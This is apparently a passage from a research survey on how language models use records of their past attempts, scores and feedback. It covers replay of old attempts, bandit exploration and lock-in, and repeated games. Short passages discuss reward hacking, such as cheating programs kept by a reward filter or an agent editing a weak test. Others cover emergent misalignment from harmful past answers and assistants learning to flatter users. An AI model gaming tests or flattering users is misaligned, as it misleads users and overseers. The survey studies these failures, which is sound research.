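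The figure of 14 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classification counts ties as insensitivity to reward. If the scores made no difference and no results tied, true scores would still come first of the three in about a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or 49. The much lower count suggests many ties, which are likely on problems that a model solves every time whatever the scores. When each run built up its own record, half of the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive.

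### Replay

Kwon and colleagues' more informative experiment measured replay, which is when a model repeats an attempt already in its record. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier attempts at a programming problem, sampled 500 new programs, and counted how many had the same code structure as one of the ten. When the model wasn't shown the attempts, 16.3% still matched, because it had written those ten itself. When it was shown the attempts without their scores, 34.3% matched.

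They also measured how much the presence of one attempt τ in the record C raises the model's probability of writing it again:

Δ(τ) = log π_θ(τ | q, C) − log π_θ(τ | q, C without τ)

averaged over the tokens of τ, the words and word fragments that make it up. For the worst attempt in a record without scores, Δ was 0.416, so each token became about 1.5 times as likely. Adding its true low score reduced Δ to 0.360, and falsely labelling it the best attempt raised Δ to 0.474. Kwon and colleagues conclude that a score changes the effect of showing an attempt by at most 14%, which is 0.058 divided by 0.416. That compares each label with no label. The difference between the true label and the false one is 0.114, or 27%.

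The replay rates below show how this affected the programs the model wrote. "Best" and "worst" are the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts in the record.

| What the model read | Replays of the worst | Replays of the best | Replays of any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% | 34.3% |
| Attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
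| Attempts all marked as failures | 2.3% | 1.7% | about 27% |
| True scores and an instruction not to repeat failures | 2.4% | 2.3% | about 30% |
| True scores, with the model reasoning before it answers | 1.3% | 5.7% | about 28% |
| Attempts and a written reflection | 1.4% | 3.0% | about 18% |
| Written reflection only | 0.5% | 1.9% | about 12% |

High scores increased replay of good attempts more than low scores reduced replay of bad ones. Showing the worst attempt raised its replay rate by 2.4 points, and adding its low score lowered the rate by only 0.6. Showing the best attempt raised its replay rate by 0.7 points, and adding its high score raised it by a further 1.2. Correcting a fault depends on the weaker effect, reducing replay of bad attempts. Neither marking all ten attempts as failures nor explicitly instructing the model to try something different reduced replay much.

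Two of the changes helped a lot. When the model wrote a short thought about the record before answering, it replayed the best attempt more than four times as often as the worst. Most current models reason before they answer, so the results without reasoning may understate how well these models use scores. Replacing the attempts with a written reflection on what had gone wrong removed the extra replay, and keeping the attempts and adding a reflection removed most of it.

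These experiments used only raw records, and tested small open models and mid-range commercial ones. Kwon and colleagues tested no model known to have over 100 billion parameters, and measured replay only in Qwen-3.5-9B. The attempts it replayed were just correct or incorrect programs. A model trained to treat cheating as wrong might be less likely to replay a cheat than an honest mistake.

### How far the findings conflict

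Monea and colleagues' results fit Kwon and colleagues' better than the two papers' titles suggest. In Naive+ and Stochastic, the software used the reward to remove failures before the model saw the examples, so the model only had to imitate correct ones. Under Naive, the model had to tell right guesses from wrong ones itself, and it learned almost nothing. Kwon and colleagues likewise found that a record of the highest-scoring attempts gave better results than a record of the lowest-scoring ones. The reward can therefore matter a great deal by determining which examples the model sees, even if the model hardly uses the reward as text.

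Stochastic still learned something when wrong guesses stayed in the record, but almost nothing without the verdicts, so those models must have made some use of the text "correct" or "incorrect". The findings conflict, perhaps because the tasks differ. A model can often judge a program by reading it, so a score adds little. It can't judge in the same way whether a customer's question belongs under a category called "label 1017", and Monea and colleagues found that learning with such meaningless labels also depended on the verdicts. The abstracts of unseen papers are a similar case. Scores seem to help most when a model can't judge an answer without them, so these tasks are a poor guide to faults that come from an established habit.

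The conflict with Song and colleagues is harder to settle because the two groups used different models and instructions, though both used ScienceWorld, and Song and colleagues did not test flipped or random scores. They found that attention to an attempt was correlated with its score in 29% of the attention heads in the last 32 layers of Qwen3-32B. Attention heads are the components that control which earlier text the model draws on. The finding is good evidence that the model registers scores, which Kwon and colleagues accept, but it doesn't show how much the scores change what the model writes.

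### A test of the Bayesian account

If models treated a record as evidence according to Bayes' rule, they should follow the rewards. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, which they had trained only to play bandit problems. Earlier theory held that with ideal training such a network would carry out posterior sampling. A posterior sampler keeps a probability for each possible set of average rewards for the arms, draws one set at random according to those probabilities, and plays the arm with the highest average in that set.

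A posterior sampler must pass two tests. If rewards are 0 or 1, its choice probabilities should depend only on how often it tried each arm and how much it earned there, so reordering the record should not change them. When Chen and colleagues sorted records from the lowest reward to the highest, the networks' choice probabilities shifted at every record length. In the second test, a network continues the record with imaginary rounds, using its own predictions as the rewards. These rounds add no information, so the choice probabilities, averaged over many continuations, should not change. They drifted in nearly every setting. Networks redesigned to ignore order still failed this test.

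With 5,000 samples per test, even a tiny deviation can be statistically significant. One of the networks earned almost as much as a true posterior sampler, so a learner can perform well without being Bayesian. But drift in the second test means a network's own output can move its behaviour in a consistent direction without new outside evidence. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study that found similar violations in general-purpose models, including GPT-4.

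### Scores and written feedback

Song and colleagues' results seem to favour numerical scores over written feedback, since their scored record beat both Self-Refine and Reflexion. But the critic in those two methods was the same model that had failed to solve the puzzle, and it had not been given the answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the critic the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. Models had up to ten attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, they received either a bare statement that it was wrong or GPT-4.1 mini's written explanation of the error, with the final answer masked.

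When its feedback included explanations, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of a set of AIME problems within ten attempts, 26.7 points more than with verdicts alone. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5%, up 10.6 points. The explanations could include steps from the correct solution. Much of the improvement may therefore come from that extra information rather than from putting feedback into words.

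Kwon and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of wording by replacing numerical scores in ScienceWorld with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". True labels worked about as well as true numbers, but flipped labels did clearly more harm than flipped numbers. The words evidently had more influence on the model, so a mistaken or dishonest remark can mislead it more than a wrong number.

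Models failed to correct many errors even when given good explanations. Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy each model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. On AIME, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below that estimate. An automated classifier examined the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had wrong after ten attempts. Depending on the task and on whether the model used extended reasoning, the classifier attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to the model not acting on clear and accurate feedback.

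On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options even after those had been rejected. A solver that ruled out each rejected option would answer every four-option question correctly by the fourth attempt. The models' initial confidence did not predict which errors would persist. Sampling 25 answers at a time and discarding those already rejected improved accuracy, but it still fell short of the estimate.

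Reflexion avoids replay by leaving out the raw attempts, and Kwon and colleagues found that in ScienceWorld it performed about as well as the record with true scores. But a model that is wrong about why it failed will write its wrong explanation down as advice. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, therefore predicts that the main difficulty will shift from producing written feedback to verifying it.

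### When a record of failures supplies the fault

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how a failure record changes the chance of the same failure. When an agent makes a faulty call to a tool, such as a calendar request with a missing date, its software normally adds the call and the error message to the context. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

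where a is the failed call, o is the error message and C is the context before the attempt. If the record discourages the call, G is positive. It was negative for all six models tested, at about −1.03 per token, which means that each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as likely. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. With this change, 83% of the effect remained, so the harm came mainly from the text of the call. In a second set of tasks, repairing Python programs, the error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, but the models' tendency to copy it was far stronger.

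Gumaan's models had only 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and within each family the larger ones copied less. Gumaan also created the faulty calls by altering correct ones. These calls started out improbable, so their probability had more room to rise than that of a model's own habitual mistake. The direction of the effect agrees with Kwon and colleagues' results, but its size may not carry over to deployed models.

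Failures in the record can also harm later steps that don't repeat them. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Runs without errors succeeded 40.1% of the time, while runs in which errors filled at least 40% of the record succeeded 6.7% of the time. Hard tasks cause both errors and failed runs, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the errors did harm. To test this, they paused runs partway, inserted failed actions that had no effect on the game, and let the model continue. Three inserted failures lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 points. Three neutral turns of the same length lowered it by almost 6, so about two-thirds of the drop came from the extra text. Across all settings, the failures lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

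How the software presents a model's past behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour itself. Context alone can cause emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow set of examples to unrelated questions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial or sports advice and then asked it other questions. Harmful replies were 30 to 32 percentage points more common when the advice appeared as the assistant's answers in a pattern for the model to continue than when the same text appeared as documents to consult. Labelling the examples as negative prevented the spread.

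Liu and colleagues found that a log of the assistant's own harmful answers led to only 3.9% harmful replies. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the figure to 52.3%, but the instruction had no such effect when the earlier advice was safe. Grok 4.1 continued harmful answers from its own past turns but largely ignored them when they appeared in a tool's output. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents.

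The label "negative example" worked for Liu and colleagues, but the label "failure" did little for Kwon and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and measured different outcomes. Liu and colleagues measured the spread of bad advice to new subjects, while Kwon and colleagues measured the copying of a program for the same problem. Kwon and colleagues' experiment is closer to a feedback loop, where the model attempts the same task again and its last attempt is an obvious starting point.

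For such loops, Gumaan's most effective change to the record was replacing the failed call with a short description of the error, which removed 76% of the increase in the call's probability. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not reduce repetition. Deleting the failure made exact repetition 2.6 times as common as under the standard record, because it restored the context that had produced the call, and a model that always picks its most probable output will do the same thing again in the same context. Wang and colleagues found that deleting failures raised the success rate in ALFWorld, but they did not measure repetition.

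Keeping only the rewarded attempts, as Naive+ does, removes honest mistakes from the record but does not protect against reward hacking. If a program gets a full score by cheating, the filter keeps it and discards the honest attempt that failed, which leaves the model with successful cheats as examples to copy.

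## Do models explore enough to abandon a bad early choice?

A model that tends to copy its own record is more likely to repeat whatever it did first. Researchers use bandit experiments to test whether a model later drops a bad first choice. In these experiments, the researchers know how good each option is, but the model can find out only by trying it.

### How a bandit experiment works

The prompt contains a description of a situation, such as a room with five coloured buttons, and an instruction to collect as much reward as possible over a set number of rounds. It also lists the model's earlier choices and the reward from each. The model outputs the name of a button. Software then draws a reward, for example 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, adds the choice and the reward to the prompt, and runs the model again.

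Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, ran this experiment on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and proposed two measures that later studies also use:

- A run has a suffix failure from round t if the model never chooses the best option in any round from t to the end. Researchers report the share of runs in which this happens, often counting from the halfway point.
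- Greedy frequency is the share of rounds in which the model picks the option with the highest average reward so far.

In the main test, the best of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best button after the halfway point (a "suffix failure") in half of its ten 100-round runs. The greedy algorithm failed this way in 48% of runs, and UCB1, which adds a bonus for rarely tried buttons, in 2%. GPT-4's median reward was still higher than UCB1's, because the runs that settled on the best button early spent few rounds on the others. The disadvantage became clear only over 500 rounds, when more than 60% of runs failed and the average reward was far below UCB1's.

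GPT-4 chose the button with the best average so far in only 52% of rounds, compared with 76% for UCB1, so greedy choices alone do not explain these failures. GPT-4 tended to press one button for many rounds, apparently even when another had a better average.

One combination of model and prompt did work. The prompt hinted that GPT-4 should explore, gave each button's number of presses and average reward instead of a raw list, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Over 200 rounds, suffix failures fell to 3% of runs. The rate was 12% when Krishnamurthy and colleagues put the raw list back.

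### Repetition, greed and the gap between knowing and doing

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues looked for the causes of such failures in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given ten buttons to choose from over 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65%. When the models could not reason before answering, all three tried about 25%. The models did most of this exploration in the first ten rounds, then kept choosing the best button they had found.

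Schmied and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition separately from that of reward. They wrote histories of random choices and repeated the last choice up to 100 times. As the repetitions increased, the 2B model became more certain to choose the repeated button, regardless of its reward, and did so up to 96% of the time. They call this frequency bias. The 27B model was greedy instead. It chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time, and repetition made it less certain of its choice.

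The two sizes would therefore keep a bad habit for different reasons. A model like the 2B one would repeat the habit because it fills the record, even if every score was low. A model like the 27B one would drop the habit after seeing something better, but might never try the alternative. Forcing the models to try every button once at the start helped more than any other change to how they explored. It brought the 27B model close to UCB1, so the larger model could use evidence about the alternatives once it had some.

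The 27B model usually failed to follow a good strategy even when it had correctly worked out what to do. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the result. It correctly identified the button with the highest score in 87% of cases. After a correct calculation, however, it followed the algorithm only 21% of the time. It usually chose the best-scoring button among those it had already tried (58% of choices in the detailed results, 64% in the paper's introduction).

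### Small accidents that become stable preferences

A model can also commit to one option when the evidence favours neither. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds in each condition. In one condition both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, so a model had no reason to prefer either.

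The models almost always started with planet X, which the prompt mentioned first. At the least random setting, DeepSeek chose the same planet in at least 80% of rounds in 97% of its runs, Gemini in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time after finding nothing. Averages across runs would have hidden this persistence. For example, at another setting, DeepSeek's choices split evenly between X and Y overall, but they varied so much between runs that most runs must have been nearly all X or nearly all Y.

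The two planets were equally rewarding in these runs, so the models' persistence with one was arbitrary and lost them no reward. When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds at the least random setting. But X was usually their first choice, so the experiment did not test whether a model that started on the worse planet would leave it.

Wang, Ward and Zhang explain the rigidity with a fitted learning model in which beliefs change slowly and choices follow them almost deterministically. However, they capped the determinism parameter at 5, and nearly every estimate reached the cap. If a find counts as 1, a learner at the cap who values one planet at 0.25 and the other at 0 still picks the second about 22% of the time. The language models switched far less often, which suggests that they were partly repeating earlier choices regardless of reward.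 They were also limited to single-token answers, so they couldn't reason first.

Adding randomness was a poor remedy. At the most random setting, Gemini switched after 51% of failures but also after 32% of successes, and it made only 50 finds in 100 rounds, down from 74.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that were allowed to reason would commit to the worse option. A model had to pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt gave each peer's record as a count and a success rate, told the model to reason carefully, and mentioned that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. This setup is close to the one that had worked for GPT-4 in 2024. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds.

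Each of the three models gave nearly every question to one peer in many runs, and in some of those runs it was the worse peer. UCB1 usually favoured the better peer while continuing to check the other. Favouring the worse peer at the end is weak evidence of a fault by itself, because 50 rounds are too few to separate 60% from 50% reliably. Even with 25 questions each, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of 14 points. Committing early, on little evidence, is the clearer fault. In many runs where the first peer was right 10% of the time and the other 50%, Qwen still gave the first peer nearly all its questions. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models.

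In a further test with success rates of 60% and 40%, Choi and colleagues counted a run as locked in if Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds:

| How Qwen chose | Runs locked in to the worse peer |
|---|---|
| From the peers' records alone | 50.0% |
| With the UCB formula in the prompt | 23.3% |
| With UCB scores from an external calculator | 0.0% |

With the records alone, Qwen ended up with the worse peer half the time, no better than choosing one at random and never switching. Once it had the exploration scores, it followed them, unlike the 27B Gemma model. The tasks differ in several ways, but a model may find it easier to act on a short list of finished scores than on a long calculation it has done itself.

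The same habit appeared when four different models could consult one another on difficult science questions. GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been the best of the three partners, but GPT-5 had barely tested the others. In a separate task, ten copies of Qwen each held a different piece of the relevant text, and copies that chose their own partners did worse than copies with random partners. Choi and colleagues got better results by letting an algorithm with an exploration bonus choose the partner.

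### What newer models do

Models from 2026 do better on some of these tests. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B three options with average rewards of 25, 50 and 75. When the options were labelled with random strings, Gemini and Qwen did about as well as UCB1, but OLMo did clearly worse.

Meaningful labels changed the results. In one condition, the worst option was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest". The rewards had no noise, so trying each option once would have revealed the best. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst, regret was 0.15 for UCB1, 0.27 for Gemini, and 0.79 for both Qwen and OLMo. When the options were items of clothing to recommend, OLMo chose the one labelled "Highest" every time, so its regret was 1.00.

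Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when the options' average rewards were −75, −50 and −25 than when they were 25, 50 and 75, even though the gaps between them were the same. A score of 2 out of 5 may therefore do less to change a model's habit than a negative score would.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave the most capable models in this group of studies a harder task. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 chose chemistry and biology experiments in ten batches, with results drawn from real datasets. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, yet their proposals stayed close to candidates already in the record. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore was unrelated to how new its proposals were. Explicitly instructing the models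 to explore changed none of the measures.

Akke and colleagues tracked which candidates the models thought best and found that these beliefs changed more than they should have in response to new results, so stubborn beliefs did not explain the models' limited exploration. A coding agent with the same weakness might readily accept that its trick had failed, then try a slight variation on it.

To test whether the record of raw results kept the proposals close, Akke and colleagues removed it from the prompt and gave the models a statistical tool that suggested experiments. The models then explored about as much as posterior sampling, which draws one possible set of rewards and acts on it. The tool probably caused some of this change, since the models relied on it more without the record. Removing the record did not clearly improve the final results, because some datasets rewarded a narrow search.

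A model can err by trying too few new candidates or by re-testing promising ones too little. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), Karim and Keon gave five models a fixed number of noisy laboratory measurements to use on new candidates or on re-testing promising ones. Three models used most of their measurements for re-testing. Another trusted single readings that may have been good by chance. On an artificial version of the task, every model made a worse final pick than a simple script did. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing and, on real protein data, helped two of them make much better picks.

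GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are older and weaker than the best models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5. The failure rates for GPT-4 and the small open models don't indicate how the best models would do on a simple bandit task. There is better evidence that models tend to stay near past attempts, since all five of the newer models that Akke and colleagues tested did this.

### Training models to explore

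Retraining a model before deployment can change how it uses its record once its weights are fixed. Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on bandit problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning and choices that paid off. This raised the share of buttons the 2B model tried by 12 percentage points. When a history contained at most ten repetitions, the model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but long repetition still influenced its choices. Adding a reward during training for trying each new button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%.

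Ordinary training on tasks can make models explore less. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents explored text-based worlds without a goal, and researchers counted how many of the important places, objects and situations they found. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% before reinforcement learning that rewarded finished tasks, and 18.8% afterward.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *When Greedy Wins* that better average results can come with more lock-in. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 50-round runs of five-armed bandits with noisy rewards, then tested it on 64 runs of 300 rounds. One version learned from worked examples of UCB1, another from the bandit's own rewards, and a third from a reward given whenever its choice matched UCB1's. The last column below counts suffix failures from round 150.

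| Learner | Average reward | Rounds on the best arm | Greedy frequency | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| UCB1 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained on worked examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained to match UCB1 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |

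The model trained to match UCB1 chose the best arm most often, but in six of the 64 runs it abandoned that arm for good. The untrained model never did so because it kept returning to every arm, which greatly reduced its reward. UCB1 itself abandoned the best arm in three runs, and these counts are too small to show that the trained model does so more often.

The model's written reasoning suggests a cause. UCB1's bonus for an arm is C√(log t / N), where t is the current round, N is how many times the learner has tried that arm, and C is a constant. The trained model usually wrote C√(log(N + 1) / N) instead. With C = 0.5, an arm tried twice has a UCB1 bonus of 0.70 at round 50 and 0.84 at round 300, so UCB1 eventually returns to it. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 however long the model ignores the arm. This avoids wasted tries over short runs, which training rewarded.

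A developer who trained an assistant in this way could therefore see its average behaviour improve while a few sessions became permanently stuck.

Another approach rewards the model for its results across several attempts, so that what it learns from a failed attempt can raise its reward. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call their version ORBIT in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. During training, a model plays the same instance of a game three times with the full record in its context, and its reward is the number of wins. The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The test used 256 instances each of two unfamiliar games, maze navigation and the code-breaking game Mastermind.

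By the third attempt, Qwen3-8B's success rate in the maze was 55% with ORBIT, 45% with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, and 22% with neither. In Mastermind, the rates were 59%, 21% and 27%, respectively. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, matched GPT-5.2 after the same training.

More exploration explains only part of the gain. After failing the first attempt, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.69 new states in the second, compared with 4.11 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 1.64 for the untrained model. Ordinary training produced most of the extra exploration, but it did not raise success on the third attempt in Mastermind. ORBIT's larger advantage there probably came from better use of what the model had already seen. Three attempts at a game with fixed rules are also very different from months of use by different people.

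### How far a fault resembles an arm

A bandit prompt lists every option, but a user who asks for an opinion on a business plan doesn't list "praise it" and "point out the error in the profit figures" as two choices, so a model may never consider the second. This may make a behavioural fault harder to abandon than a bad arm. Karim and Keon's models also ran short of new ideas, which is partly why a list of untried candidates helped them.

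Deployment may be easier in another respect, because a failed test or an angry user can be a much stronger signal than the small gaps and noisy rewards in most of these bandits. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues used four buttons and widened the gap from 20 to 50 percentage points, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures under most of their prompts. The bandit results apply best to weak feedback, such as ratings that are only slightly lower for biased answers than for fair ones.

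As with the option called "Highest", a model's prior expectations about honesty or flattery may also outweigh a few ratings, for better or worse.

The rewards in these experiments are accurate, so finding the option with the highest reward always counts as success. In a coding task with a weak test, that option may be to edit the test. An agent that has learned to try something new after each failure is then more likely to find it, and an agent that uses its record of past attempts well is more likely to return to it.

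## What do models learn over many rounds of a game?

In a repeated game, the same players meet every round and choose at the same time. Unlike in a bandit experiment, each player's reward depends on everyone's choices. Deployed models often face something similar. Users change what they ask for once they know how an assistant responds, and agents from different companies may bargain or compete many times.

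The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, used these penalties for one version, with the row player's penalty first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

Defecting always lowers a player's own penalty, from 2 to 0 if the other player cooperates and from 10 to 6 if the other defects. But each player's penalty is 6 if both defect, compared with 2 if both cooperate.

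### Low regret can leave everyone worse off

If both players cooperate for ten rounds, each has a total penalty of 20. A player who always defected against the same moves would have had no penalty, so each player's regret is 20. If both defect for ten rounds, each has a total penalty of 60 and a regret of zero.

A general theorem covers such cases. If every player's average regret shrinks to zero, the frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution σ over joint choices a such that, for every player i and every fixed action b,

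E_σ[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E_σ[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)]

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff and a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' choices. The condition means that no player could gain on average by committing to a single action in advance while the others' choices stayed the same. The equilibrium is "correlated" because the players' choices may be linked, for example through their shared history. It is "coarse" because the condition covers only a switch to one fixed action, not subtler changes such as defecting only when one had been about to cooperate.

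To prove this, let σ be the actual frequencies of joint choices over T rounds. For the best fixed action b, the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is Regretᵢ(T)/T, player i's average regret. If this shrinks to zero for every player, the condition holds in the limit. The theorem concerns frequencies over the whole run, so the players may keep changing their choices from round to round.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is permanent mutual defection, because a player who ever cooperates would gain by always defecting. Other games have several, some much better than others. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. In the *FAIRGAME* version, a match gives 10 points to the player who prefers that option and 7 to the other, and a mismatch gives both nothing. If the players take turns, each averages 8.5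 points. Neither would gain by always choosing the same option, since even always choosing their favourite would average only 5 against a partner who alternates. It is also an equilibrium for each player to choose their own favourite with probability 10/17, independently in each round. They then mismatch more than half the time and average 4.1 points each.

Two assistants competing for the same users could both learn to flatter them, even if both companies and all their users would be better off with honest assistants. This would happen if both assistants were no-regret learners and flattery attracted users whatever the rival did.

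### How much regret models have

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the regret of GPT-4 and other models of that period. The models had full feedback on every earlier round and replied with a probability for each action. The prompt told the models to use the history but did not explain how or mention regret.

Park and colleagues tested the models with losses that were random, followed a steady trend, or rose and fell in a wave. They checked whether average regret fell in more than half of the steps. They also fitted a curve in which regret grows in proportion to t^β, where β below 1 means average regret shrinks. The models passed these tests in most settings, and GPT-4 sometimes had less regret than standard no-regret algorithms.

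Over 500 rounds, GPT-4o learned more slowly than the algorithms. With uniformly random losses, its β was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge. At those rates, doubling the number of rounds reduces average regret by about 10% for GPT-4o and 24% for the algorithm. In these longer runs, the prompt gave only each action's total loss so far.

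The models also had low regret in six kinds of two-player game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. They saw only what each of their own actions would have earned, not the payoff matrix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can keep regret low only by defecting almost every time, so a model with low regret did not sustain cooperation.

Park and colleagues also found two simple loss sequences on which GPT-4 failed, with tests showing no reliable sign that its average regret was shrinking. In one, the better of two actions alternated from round to round, with some noise in the losses. GPT-4 had done well when the alternation was perfectly regular, apparently because it could predict the next round. In the other, the losses depended on the model's own choices. The action it gave the higher probability had a loss of 10, and the other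 had a loss of 0. A model that puts all its probability on one action then loses 10 in every round, while sticking with the better action throughout would have lost at most 5 per round on average. A model can avoid this by keeping the two probabilities close to equal.

To address these failures, Park and colleagues proposed regret-loss, a training loss based on regret itself that needs no examples of correct actions. They proved that, for a very simple transformer, minimising this loss can lead to the follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm. When they trained transformers this way, average regret shrank on both of the sequences where GPT-4 had failed.

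### Unforgiving play and a failure to take turns

Regret measures a whole run with one number, which can hide how a model responds to particular events. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) examines those responses more closely. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 1,224 ten-round games against each other. They answered with a single token, so they could not reason first. They did well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games that require coordination.

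In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 played ten rounds against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, even as the program's record of cooperation grew. This could be entrenchment, or GPT-4 may have been maximising its score, since defecting against a player who always cooperates earns the most points. That would also explain why it defected in all ten rounds when Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the program would defect only once. When the prompt instead mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again in round three.

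GPT-4's behaviour in the Battle of the Sexes is clearer evidence of a fault, because it lowered the model's own score. Its partner was a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. With the *FAIRGAME* payoffs, that would earn 5 points per round, while matching the partner would earn 8.5. Changing the order of the options, their labels, the units or the payoffs did not lead GPT-4 to alternate.

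GPT-4 had nevertheless picked up the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next move, it did so correctly from round five as a player and from round three as an observer. It began to alternate from round six, but only when it had to predict the partner's move before making its own. The 27B Gemma model in the bandit experiments had a similar gap between working out the right choice and making it. Models that reason before answering may predict the partner's move without a special prompt.

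### The form of the record

How the software presents the history can also affect whether a model adapts. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o act as drivers who chose a route in each of 40 rounds. The first of two road networks had two routes. On either route, a driver lost 210 points plus 10 for every driver on it. If nine drivers took each route, everyone lost 300 points, and nobody could lose less by switching.

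The researchers tried eight forms of history, which combined three choices:

- The prompt contained either the full chat, including the model's own earlier replies, or a compact list of each round's results.
- The feedback was either the driver's payoff or its regret for that round, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route.
- The history included either only the driver's own choices or the number of drivers on every route.

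When the drivers read the full chat, only about 15% took the less busy route in a typical round, compared with about 40% when they read a compact list. This crowding did not show up in averages over the whole game. In one full-chat condition, the two routes averaged 9.03 and 8.97 drivers, almost exactly the ideal split. The compact lists also reduced regret to between a fifth and a quarter of its full-chat level. Drivers who read them moved closer to an even split over the rounds, while those who read the full chat showed little or no such trend. An experimenter who had tried only the full chat might have concluded that GPT-4o could not learn this game.

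The compact list that Goodyear and colleagues call a summary still contained the result of every round. It mainly left out the model's own earlier replies, with their reasoning. After reading some of the chats, the researchers suspect that drivers with the full history often reacted only to the latest round. The summary that Park and colleagues used gave only totals, which removed the order of events. GPT-4 did much worse with those totals than with the full history when the losses followed a pattern over time. A shorter record can therefore help if it removes distracting text, or hurt if it removes useful evidence.

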